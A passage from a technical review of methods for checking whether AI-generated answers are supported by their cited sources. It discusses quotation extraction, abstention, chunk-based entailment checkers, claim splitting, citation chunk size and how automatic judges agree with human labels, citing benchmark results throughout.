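An operator can try to prevent these failures as well as measure them. The strictest method is to restrict the system's output to passages that software has copied from permitted sources. Some systems let the model write the quotations instead, as EVis+ did. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of Pleias-RAG, a family of small models that generate an answer and its supporting quotations in one pass, which gives them more freedom in choosing what to quote. But models that write their own quotations can get them wrong. In the EBU's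 study, journalists reported significant issues with misquoted or misattributed quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations.

Exact copying does not preserve the context of a passage. Software could copy "Repairs will cost £2 million" perfectly and leave out the update to that figure. Hirsch and colleagues tested for this kind of error in extracts that two of the research systems had copied from web pages. For 3.8% of the extracts from AI-Q and 6.4% from MS-Agent, the full document did not support the extract as it stood. An answer made only of quotations may also be awkward to read, and any sentence the model writes to connect them needs its own check.

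Abstention is a less restrictive method. The system leaves out claims it can't support, and declines to answer if nothing useful remains. The four news assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier test. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know".

Abstaining can also introduce a false claim. "The sources do not mention this" is a claim about the entire collection, so it is true only if the search missed nothing. ChatGPT wrongly told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information about the World Cup.

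A third method is to check each claim automatically before the user sees the answer, and to delete or rewrite the ones that fail. Take the earlier answer of 20 sentences, each with a 0.95 probability of support, and add a checker that catches 90% of unsupported sentences but also rejects 5% of supported ones. An unsupported sentence now gets through with probability 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, so the chance that the released answer is contained is:

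(1 − 0.005)²⁰ ≈ 0.90

That is a large improvement on 0.36. But the checker deletes an average of 0.95 good sentences and 0.90 bad ones from each answer, so more than half of its deletions are mistakes. A stricter checker would let fewer bad sentences through but delete more good ones. These error rates are invented, and real checkers may do worse on the claims that are hardest to judge.

### Reading a value again on its cited page

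A checker can be biased by the answer it is checking, because it is easy to find a number on a page and assume that it is the right one. Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *EviSearch*, try to avoid this in a system that extracts data from reports of prostate cancer trials. For each trial, the system fills in a table row with 133 columns, such as the number of patients in each group or the rate of a side effect. Two agents extract the values independently. A third makes its own extraction before it sees theirs, and then settles on a value. The last stage is a verifier, which works as follows:

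1. It receives the proposed value and reads the cited page, as text and as an image.
2. It works out its own answer to the column's question before comparing it with the proposed value.
3. If the two agree, the system admits the value with the page number and a supporting quotation.
4. If they disagree, the system still admits the value, but marks it as uncorroborated and sends it to a human reviewer.

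If the system leaves a cell empty, it has to list the pages it read and what they contain about the question, so that a reviewer can check the abstention.

The researchers tried a stricter rule that rejected values the verifier could not reproduce, but 53% of the values it removed were correct. The verifier's failure to find a value on a page therefore does not prove that the value is absent.

Every value in the finished tables had a page and a quotation, and the verifier reproduced 98.9% of them. Accuracy against the clinicians' own tables was 91.7%. Part of the gap comes from cells that the system left empty or filled incompletely, which lower the accuracy but not the verification rate. The rest comes from wrong values that the verifier confirmed. The extraction agents and the verifier run on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so they may misread a page or a column's definition in the same way.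 One extraction agent alone was slightly more accurate, at 92.3%, so the extra stages helped show where the errors were but did not reduce their number.

The system also flags cells for human review when the two extraction agents disagree. The flagged cells made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors. Correcting all of those errors would raise accuracy to 95.2%. The other 60% of the errors were in cells that the system had not flagged.

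### Rejecting claims without evidence

Some organisations need a record of why they made a decision, for example when a public agency decides whether someone is eligible for a benefit. Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes that a language model should draft the argument for such a decision as a graph of claims, rules, evidence and assumptions. Fixed software then decides whether the draft can enter the official record. It accepts a graph only if:

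- every claim has a link to at least one piece of evidence, or carries a label as an assumption that a person must approve;
- all the evidence comes from authorised sources;
- the graph includes every step that the rules require, such as an identity check;
- no claims directly conflict, unless the graph shows the conflict openly;
- the record identifies the model, the prompt, the retrieved material and any human edits behind each generated part.

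If the draft fails, the software lists the violations and the system revises it. Unlike a language model, the software applies its rules the same way every time, and it can reliably catch a missing link or an omitted step. These guarantees save an auditor from having to look for gaps by hand.

The rule excludes only claims without a link, so it does not support Moghaddam's statement that unsupported claims cannot enter the record. For example, a claim that Mill Bridge is safe for pedestrians could pass by linking to the notice of the bridge's closure to vehicles. The revision process could encourage such links, because a model can satisfy a complaint about missing evidence by attaching the most closely related authorised document. To exclude unsupported claims, the design would need a separate test of whether the evidence entails the claim, and the guarantee would depend on that test's accuracy.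 The paper illustrates the design with worked examples but does not measure how often unsupported claims get through.

### Contained and still misleading

Every method here acts on the claims an answer makes, so none can detect a fact the answer leaves out. An answer that stays within its source will normally still do so after a claim is deleted, and an empty answer does so automatically. A system that deletes any claim that fails a check will therefore tend to produce shorter answers, and will sometimes delete a warning or exception that the reader needed.

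The permitted sources can be incomplete. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The journalist who assessed the answer objected that these pages don't mention the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office. An answer could follow all three pages faithfully and still omit these changes. In the EBU's study, 14% of answers had significant problems with missing context.

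Even after someone had corrected its error about refunds, the shop's assistant could mislead a customer in the same way. It could say "We issue refunds within five working days of receiving the goods", which follows directly from the Payments Help page, but omit that page's warning that the bank may take another week. A customer who needs the money by a certain date needs both facts.

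## Checking support chunk by chunk

To test containment as defined, a checker must compare each claim with all the permitted sources together. This is feasible for a shop with two short pages, but a research agent may open hundreds of long ones. Many automatic methods therefore cut the sources into chunks and compare a claim with one chunk at a time. This saves computation and shows where the evidence is, but the verdict can depend on where the sources are cut.

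### Why checkers cut up long sources

Developers trained most NLI models on pairs of single sentences, and many can read only a few hundred tokens. Early methods therefore compared every sentence of the output with every sentence of the source. *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents* (Lattimer, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is slow and produces scores that are too low, because a claim may depend on several sentences that no single comparison contains. The television scripts in the paper's test average 309 lines of dialogue, so checking a four-sentence summary of a script that long takes 1,236 comparisons. The paper's method, SCALE, uses much larger chunks of the source and keeps the highest score.

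SCALE can also narrow the evidence down to one line by repeatedly splitting the source in two and keeping the half that gives the claim more support. For 309 lines, this takes about nine rounds, or 18 comparisons. But the search never returns to a half it has discarded, so it can't correct an early wrong choice.

Current models can read far longer texts, so length is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that chunks are still useful because a model that reads everything at once may overlook a small contradiction. The paper compares its chunk-based method with a single prompt that gave GPT-4o mini the whole answer and all its sources. The F1 score for deciding whether an answer contained an error was 0.776 with the chunk-based method and 0.727 with the single prompt. For marking the faulty words, the scores were 0.404 and 0.081. The single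 prompt also didn't split the answer into claims, so chunks may account for only part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the extra work helps a lot when an auditor has to find the error, but only a little when an operator just needs a verdict on the whole answer.

### The procedure

Methods differ in detail, but most follow the same steps:

1. A model splits the output into claims.
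2. Software splits the sources into chunks of a fixed size, such as 15 sentences or 500 tokens.
3. A checker scores each claim against each chunk. An NLI model gives three probabilities, for support, contradiction and neither.
4. Software combines the scores into a verdict on each claim, and then on the whole output.

The usual way to combine the scores for a claim *c* is to keep the highest one. If *p*(*d*ₖ, *c*) is the probability that chunk *d*ₖ supports the claim, then:

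support(*c*) = max over all *k* of *p*(*d*ₖ, *c*)

The claim passes if this number reaches a threshold, often 0.5, so a single chunk can be enough to pass it. The whole output usually fails if any claim fails.

### Errors at the cut

Take an invented article about a medical trial, which software has cut into three chunks:

- **Chunk 1:** "The Harbour trial gave 2,000 older people vitamin D or a placebo to see whether it would prevent falls."
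- **Chunk 2:** "It found no benefit."
- **Chunk 3:** "Correction: the Harbour team mislabelled the two groups. Vitamin D did reduce falls."

The claim is "The Harbour trial found no benefit". A checker might give these scores, which are also invented:

| Text the checker receives | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Chunk 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Chunks 1 and 2 together | 0.97 | 0.01 |
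| Chunk 3 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The whole article | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Suppose first that the article ends after chunk 2. Together, the two chunks support the claim, but chunk 1 gives no result and chunk 2 doesn't identify the trial. The highest score for a single chunk is 0.30, so the claim fails the check.

Now suppose the article includes the correction and the software uses larger chunks, with the first two passages in one and the correction in the other. The highest score is 0.97, so the claim passes, although the article as a whole contradicts it. Software that keeps only the highest support score ignores the correction, however strongly it conflicts with the claim. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar fault in the extracts that research agents copied from web pages. The full page did not support some of these extracts.

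*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured how much support is lost when a checker sees only part of the evidence, using questions whose answers depend on more than one passage. A single necessary chunk received an average support probability of 0.103, less than a fifth of the 0.560 that the necessary pair received together.

An obvious response is to check pairs of chunks, which the same study did for the top five search results. Pairs reached an AUROC of 0.811, compared with 0.620 for single chunks. AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. However, the number of pairs grows from 10 for five chunks to 1,225 for 50, and some claims need three or more chunks to support them.

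### When any chunk is enough

Keeping the highest score also gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that it wrongly accepts an unsupported claim with probability *q* each time it compares the claim with a chunk, and that these errors are independent. With *K* chunks, the probability of at least one false accept is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴷ

| Number of chunks | Chance of at least one false accept when *q* is 2% |
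|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

To keep the risk at 5% with 50 chunks, the checker would need an error rate of about 0.1% per chunk.

Real errors are correlated, as they are with unsupported sentences in an answer. The checker is far more likely to mistake a chunk about a different vitamin D trial for support than one about shipping. At the same average error rate, the figure for 50 chunks could be anywhere from 2%, if the checker wrongly accepts the same few claims on every chunk, to 100%, if it wrongly accepts every unsupported claim on one chunk.

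The same kind of rule causes false alarms in programs that look for invented references. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared two ways of combining results from three bibliographic databases. The first flagged a reference if any one database had no match, and it wrongly flagged 73% of genuine references. The second flagged a reference only if all three had no match, which reduced this to 5% but missed more references with corrupted details. The exact rates depend on a simplified comparison of titles, but both methods used that comparison and the same databases, so the rule alone caused the difference.

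The arithmetic suggests that cutting up a source should make a checker too lenient. In practice, Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, mostly found the opposite. They used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a checker that can read long documents whole, and ran it a second time on the same documents in chunks of about 500 words, keeping the best result for each claim. The comparison covered 12 datasets and only documents long enough to need cutting. These are the results for four of the datasets:

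| Dataset | Supported claims accepted: whole / chunks | Unsupported claims rejected: whole / chunks |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 84.4% / 63.3% | 86.5% / 90.6% |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 92.3% / 83.0% | 24.4% / 37.8% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank (meeting summaries) | 90.6% / 82.0% | 63.7% / 69.6% |
| ClaimVerify (answers from search products) | 90.3% / 89.9% | 58.8% / 59.3% |

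With chunks, the checker accepted fewer supported claims on all 12 datasets. It also rejected more unsupported claims on 11 of them and the same number on the twelfth. Overall, it accepted claims about 6 percentage points less often.

To find out why, Godbole and Jia measured how much cutting a document splits up a claim's wording. They took the share of the claim's adjacent word pairs that appear anywhere in the document and subtracted the largest share that appears in any one chunk. "The Harbour trial found no benefit" has five such pairs. The article contains four of them, but chunks 1 and 2 contain two each, so the difference is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4. When the difference was above zero, cutting the document changed more than 10% of verdicts from accept to reject on 8 of 11 datasets. Changes from reject to accept stayed below 5%. An operator can calculate this difference without running a checker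 and use it to pick out claims that need a second look.

These results are compatible with the arithmetic. A document slightly longer than 500 words yields only two chunks, which leaves little room for false accepts to build up. Even with whole documents, the checker accepted about three quarters of the unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN, so the stricter chunk-by-chunk check had many existing errors to remove. False accepts could still become the larger problem when a program searches hundreds of chunks. For ordinary documents, though, the evidence is that chunking mainly leads checkers to reject claims that the source supports.

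Other ways of combining scores may work better than keeping the highest. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three methods on 166 scientific claims, each with five retrieved sentences. Weighting every sentence by its relevance gave an F1 score of 0.724. Taking the strongest support and the strongest contradiction gave 0.645, and using only the top sentence gave 0.571. But every claim had evidence for or against it, so the test couldn't measure how often each method accepts a claim that has no evidence.

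### Overlaps, several sizes and a second pass

The simplest protection against a bad cut is to overlap the chunks. If each chunk has *W* sentences and shares *O* of them with the next, any *O* + 1 consecutive sentences will appear together in at least one chunk. Yu and colleagues' method, RT4CHART, uses chunks of 25 sentences with an overlap of 10, so evidence within 11 consecutive sentences always appears together in at least one chunk. Evidence spread further apart may still be split between chunks.

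A checker can also use several chunk sizes at once. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, divide each source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives at most 31 chunks. Large pieces keep distant sentences together, and small ones make it easier to spot a contradiction in a single sentence. Their system, HallDetect, then calculates:

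score(*c*) = best support − best contradiction

The two numbers can come from different chunks, so a correction in one chunk can cancel support in another. In the Harbour article, the score is 0.97 − 0.95, or 0.02. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole output.

Subtracting the numbers loses information. A claim with almost no evidence either way, scoring 0.03 and 0.01, would also get 0.02. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) keeps the two numbers separate and gives each claim one of four labels. A claim is supported or contradicted if only one number reaches its threshold, unknown if neither does, and contested if both do. The Harbour claim would be contested, which would prompt a reviewer to look at both passages. The paper recommends withholding an answer if an essential claim is contested.

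RT4CHART instead adds a second pass over the whole text. In the local pass, a model labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not found in every chunk. One contradiction is enough to label the claim contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough to label it supported. In the global pass, the model reads all the retrieved text and decides again, using the local result only as a hint about where to look. Each local label has its own likely mistake:

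| Local result | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Not found | The evidence is spread over several chunks |
| Contradicted | Text elsewhere resolves the apparent conflict |
| Supported | Text elsewhere overrides the support |

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with the rules for a free trial. One sentence allows extensions only on the free-trial plan, the next allows them only for new users who verify their identity, and another, two sentences later, allows one extension of seven days. An answer includes the claim that verified new users can extend the free trial once, by seven days. The chunks overlap but contain only two sentences each, so no chunk has all the evidence and the local pass finds no support. The global pass combines the three sentences and accepts the claim.

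The benefit of the second pass varied between the two test sets. On 408 answers from RAGTruth++, it increased the share of faulty answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8%, while the share of warnings that were correct barely changed. On the larger RAGTruth-Enhance, it caught more faulty answers (92.0%, up from 88.1%) but raised more false alarms, and the F1 score stayed at 0.845.

Chunk size mattered more. Shrinking chunks from 25 sentences to 15, with the same overlap of 10, lowered the share of warnings that were correct on RAGTruth-Enhance from 77.2% to 63.6%, but lowered the share of faulty answers caught only from 92.1% to 89.5%. The smaller chunks mainly added false alarms, which fits Godbole and Jia's results. Chunks of 35 sentences did about as well as those of 25.

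A global pass is practical for RAG, where the retrieved text is often dozens of sentences long, but it is much harder to apply to everything a research agent has read.

### When the search misses the evidence

For longer material, a program can first search for the chunks most likely to bear on a claim and check only those. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use this design to audit research agents:

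1. Software cuts every document into chunks of 15 sentences.
2. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning, discards chunks whose similarity to the claim is below 0.4.
3. A second model ranks the rest, and the top five go forward.
4. An NLI model checks the claim against these chunks. If it is more than 99% confident of support, the claim passes.
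5. A language model decides the remaining cases. The claim passes if at least one document supports it.

Checking five chunks instead of 50 reduces the chance of a false accept from 64% to 10% in the earlier calculation. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the five chunks most similar to a claim are also the ones a checker is most likely to accept wrongly. The search can also miss the evidence. If it finds the evidence for 90% of supported claims, and the checker accepts 95% of those, only 85.5% of supported claims pass. Most of the supported claims that fail do so because the search missed their evidence, but the checker gives them the same label as claims that the agent made up.

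This effect can be large. In their own tests on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, Zhan and colleagues varied only the similarity threshold. Accuracy rose from 94.3% at a threshold of 0.3 to a peak of 95.2% at 0.4, then fell to 91.9% at 0.5, 86.4% at 0.6 and 80.3% at 0.7.

Raising the threshold can only remove chunks, and the test counts both refuted claims and claims without evidence as unsupported. The fall in accuracy above 0.4 therefore probably comes from supported claims that lost their evidence. The researchers also tried chunks of 1 to 20 sentences. Accuracy was poor below 5 sentences, levelled off after 13 and peaked at 15.

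The consequences are more serious in an audit of a real agent, because the method also classifies the agent's fault. When a cited claim fails, the program searches all the documents the agent retrieved. It records a misattribution if one of them supports the claim and a fabrication if none does. If the program misses the supporting chunk in the cited document, it can therefore record a good citation as a misattribution, or as a fabrication if no other document contains the fact. The same can happen to a claim that needs evidence from two documents, because the program requires a single document to support the whole claim.

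Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how often the search misses evidence in real research sessions, because nobody has marked where the evidence is. Their language model treats ambiguous claims as supported, which offsets some of these errors, but it can't detect support in a chunk it never receives. Anyone who wants to hold an agent's operator responsible for a fabrication should first see which chunks the program checked.

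### Splitting the answer

Splitting up the answer can also cause errors. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence saying that John Smith argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A program might extract only the claim that John Smith supports government regulations. If Smith opposes regulating healthcare, a checker could find evidence of that and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was correct.

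Lost context can also lead to the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a sentence calls someone named Miller the architect of President Trump's immigration policies, and a program shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect". The search then finds a different Miller, who designs buildings. The claim passes, but the audit record links it to a page about the wrong person.

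Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, is meant to prevent this in three stages. A language model first removes content that nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguity and resolves it only if the question and the surrounding text make the meaning clear. If they don't, Claimify extracts nothing from the sentence. Otherwise, the model splits the sentence into claims and puts any context it has added in square brackets, so that a reviewer can see what it inferred. Skipping sentences with unresolved ambiguity avoids checking a misreading, but an audit of containment would have to send them to a person, since otherwise nobody would check them.

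The researchers compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The answers supported 99.0% of Claimify's claims, and those claims covered 87.6% of the answers' verifiable details. VeriScore, another method, did about as well on support (99.2%) but covered only 56.1% of the details. A checker that receives only VeriScore's claims could approve an answer while leaving nearly half of its verifiable details unchecked.

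To test for missing context, the researchers had a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then searched for evidence on both versions and reached a verdict on each. With Google search, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one, as in the Miller example. Claimify outperformed the other methods by only about two percentage points. GPT-4o did both the extraction and the evaluation, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

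The size of the claims also affects comparisons between checkers. *MedSNIP* (2026) compared single facts with longer snippets in checks of medical text. When one false unit made the whole text false, snippets did better in 7 of 14 settings. When a text counted as false only if every unit was false, single facts did slightly better on one dataset. A result that favours one claim size may therefore depend on how the researchers combined the verdicts.

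### How much text a citation should cover

Chunk size also matters when a model cites its sources, because the chunk is usually the smallest unit it can cite. Developers often prefer single-sentence chunks, which are quick to read. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2026) tested whether using such small chunks makes the citations worse.

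Four open models, with between 8 billion and 120 billion parameters, answered 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite. Each model received the complete source, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited chunk numbers as it answered. In total, the models produced 60,976 statements.

A simple comparison of chunk sizes would be unfair, because two citations cover two sentences with the smallest chunks and 16 sentences with chunks of eight. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the statements by how much text they cited:

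cited volume = number of cited chunks × sentences per chunk

The researchers compared chunk sizes only among statements that cited a similar number of sentences, such as 8 to 15. A language model scored the citations using LongBench-Cite's rules. Under these rules, a chunk counts towards precision if any part of it is relevant, and recall depends on all the cited text together. In a sample of 200 statements, the F1 scores exactly matched the researchers' own labels 81% of the time.

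These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Sentences cited | F1 with the smallest chunks | F1 with the best chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 0.588 (2 sentences) |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1) | 0.687 (4) |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (1) | 0.667 (8) |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2) | 0.677 (4) |
| 32–63 | 0.495 (4) | 0.688 (32) |

The main analysis covered the four groups with at least four cited sentences, which gives 16 combinations of model and group. The best chunk size was 4 or 8 sentences in 12 combinations and 16 or 32 in the other four. The smallest available size was never the best, and the best size improved on it by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. ALCE's 100-word passages are roughly five sentences long, which is close to the usual best size.

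The best chunk size also depended on the task. When Llama 3.3 70B cited 16 to 31 sentences, it did best with 4-sentence chunks on questions that combine facts from different places, and with 16-sentence chunks on summaries of government reports, where the evidence comes in long continuous passages. Chunk size hardly affected the quality of the answers. Moving from single sentences to the size with the best citations changed each model's correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

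Chunk size even changed which model seemed best. For statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, the ranking was:

| Rank | Chunks of 2 sentences | Chunks of 16 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| 2 | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| 3 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |

A developer who chose a model from a benchmark with two-sentence chunks could therefore pick the wrong one for a product that cites paragraphs.

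Wang and colleagues calculate about a 0.003% chance that the smallest chunks would lose all 16 comparisons by luck. This overstates the statistical evidence because it treats each comparison as a coin toss, although the smallest size competed with two or three others each time. If every size had been equally likely to win, the smallest would have lost all 16 about 0.6% of the time, which is still unlikely. In a more convincing test, the best size for each task was chosen on half of the questions and applied to the other half. This raised F1 by 16% to 30% compared with single sentences.

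Part of the gain also comes from the scoring. Suppose a model cites eight sentences, three of them relevant. If each sentence is a separate citation, precision is 3/8. If the sentences are grouped into two chunks that each contain a relevant sentence, precision is 2/2. The reader gets the same text, but with full recall the F1 score rises from 0.55 to 1. Wang and colleagues respond that recall doesn't depend on how the text is divided, and that it usually fell with the largest chunks. That drop shows that very large chunks do harm, but not how much of the improvement from small to medium chunks is real. Some of it probably is, because in their analysis of the two largest models, recall was also highest with eight-sentence chunks.

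Wang and colleagues argue that single-sentence citations, which are meant to be faster to check, are often less convenient than they sound. When models cited 8 to 15 separate sentences for a statement, they cited about nine on average, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. A reader would have to find about nine scattered sentences and discard most of them.

But these citations were not typical, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. With single-sentence chunks, it produced 339 statements in that group and 1,253 that cited only two or three sentences. The main analysis also leaves out statements that cited exactly one sentence, which are the best case for short citations. And holding the cited volume constant hides a burden that readers would notice, since a product that cites eight-sentence chunks makes them read all eight sentences even when one would be enough.

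The researchers did not measure how long people take to check a citation, and they treat the trade-off as an open question. While labelling their sample, they had the impression that they often needed to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, and that when a citation had 16 or more, the effort went into finding the relevant part. A product could avoid some of this effort by citing a paragraph and highlighting its key sentence, which a search like SCALE's could locate.

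The study also gave every model the complete source, so the relevant evidence was always in the prompt. In a RAG system, chunk size also affects what the search finds, so a size that works well for citations could still be a poor choice if it makes the right passage harder to retrieve.

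## How well automatic checkers agree with human judgement

Two checkers can disagree even when they read the same text. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations that failed ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending only on the checker, so an operator could truthfully report either figure.

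### Five kinds of checker

Every checker compares a claim with a passage, but the methods differ, and so do their typical errors.

| Family | What it calculates | What can score well without supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The share of the two texts' distinct words that occur in both | A passage that denies the claim in the same words |
| Embedding similarity | How close the two texts' embeddings are | A passage on the same topic that lacks the claimed fact |
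| NLI model | The probability that the passage entails the claim | A passage that supports only some of the facts in the claim |
| Purpose-built checker | A probability of support, after training on documents and faulty claims | A passage that lacks one link in a long inference |
| Prompted language model | A verdict or score, following written instructions | A slight overstatement, or a fact the model knows from training |

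Word overlap is especially weak at detecting contradiction. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with human labels, Goo and colleagues found that claims had an average word overlap of 0.064 with passages that supported them and 0.055 with passages that refuted them. Embedding methods can compare whole texts or, like BERTScore, match them token by token.

The best-known purpose-built checker is MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024). Godbole and Jia used a larger version of it in their chunking tests. Tang, Laban and Durrett trained it partly on manufactured examples, which they made in two ways. In the first, they split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that establish it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and other versions that each omit one sentence, which usually do not. The second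 method deleted sentences from real documents. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing NLI dataset.

Their best model has 770 million parameters. Its balanced accuracy across ten datasets was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, and checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. But it gives no reasons for its scores and assumes that a single document can support the whole claim.

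### An audit of eight scorers

Developers often treat these scores as interchangeable. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether they are, using a collection that Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) assembled in *AttributionBench*. The test set has 1,610 claims with cited evidence and human labels, half of them supported. They come from four datasets:

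- AttributedQA has short factual answers.
- LFQA has long answers to everyday questions.
- Stanford-GenSearch has answers from the AI search products that Liu, Zhang and Liang audited in 2023.
- ExpertQA has answers to questions from specialists.

Ding and colleagues added HAGRID, an independent set of 2,150 items with long answers and short cited quotations. The table gives each scorer's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level.

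| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA | HAGRID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.752 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 | 0.719 |
| MPNet embeddings | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| Overlap and MiniLM combined | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 | 0.722 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 | 0.793 |
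| NLI, general training | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 | 0.800 |
| NLI, fact-checking training | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 | 0.787 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 | 0.791 |

The general NLI model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but barely better than chance on LFQA. The ranking of the eight scorers largely reversed between those two datasets, with a Kendall's τ of −0.64 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite order). No scorer was within the 95% confidence interval of the best one on all four AttributionBench datasets.

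Ding and colleagues then imitated a developer who has no labels for a new dataset and picks the scorer with the best average on the other three. The AUROCs above give these results:

| New dataset | Scorer picked | Its AUROC | Best AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.212 |
| LFQA | NLI, general training | 0.531 | 0.909 | 0.378 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | MiniCheck | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
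| ExpertQA | MiniCheck | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.041 |

The average loss is 0.172. Using MiniCheck every time would have lost only 0.044, although it was not the best scorer on any of the four datasets. Four datasets is a small sample, and LFQA alone accounts for more than half of the total loss. But in a second test on eight other datasets, MiniCheck was best on four and lost 0.015 on average, while the general NLI model ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. MiniCheck is therefore a sensible default for someone without labels. But these losses are relative to the best of the eight scorers, and on ExpertQA even the best one was poor.

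The other two entailment-trained checkers did much better on LFQA than the NLI model, which suggests a problem with this model rather than with the whole approach. Long evidence may contribute to the model's failure, since LFQA's evidence averages 321 words, compared with 103 on AttributedQA, and the model came first on HAGRID, where evidence is short. However, doubling the amount of text the model could read did not help, and within LFQA it did only 0.06 better on short evidence than on long. Long answers alone do not explain the failure either, given the model's result on HAGRID.

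TRUE, the NLI model that ALCE uses, agreed fairly well with human raters on ALCE's own answers, but its performance varies across datasets. In Li and colleagues' tests, its F1 score was 85.2 on AttributedQA, 80.4 on LFQA and 54.5 on ExpertQA.

### Language models as judges

Ding and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 rate the support for 480 of the claims from 0 to 1. Its AUROC was 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. It avoided the cheaper scorers' sharp drops in AUROC, but BERTScore scored higher on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch. Claude also cost about 100 times as much, and its ratings can change between runs.

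15% of the claims received no usable score. Counting each of these as 0.5 lowers the four results by 0.02 to 0.03. However, the test may understate what the model can do, because the prompt cut off the evidence after 1,500 characters, which would remove part of an average LFQA passage.

Checking one model with a second is less reassuring than it seems. On 160 claims, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.832) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47). Either the two models share some errors or some of the labels are wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the models' agreement alone.

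Other recent comparisons differ on whether automatic checkers are more lenient or stricter than people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims and agreed with a language-model judge 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 tended to be stricter, flagging 12 claims that one annotator considered supported, out of 102. A correction that works for one judge could therefore make another less accurate.

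Agreement can also be high. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the small model GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of three annotators on five citation classification tasks, with kappa between 0.788 and 0.879. The annotators also agreed closely with one another, which suggests the categories were clear.

Li and colleagues examined 321 judging errors by GPT-3.5, a much older model, and found that about two thirds came from overlooking or misreading details. For instance, the model accepted the claim that a man became a traitor when the source described him as a party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". Stricter instructions mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate at judging answers from Microsoft's New Bing, but warns that the result may be biased because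 New Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the model was judging its own output.

### What the human labels can bear

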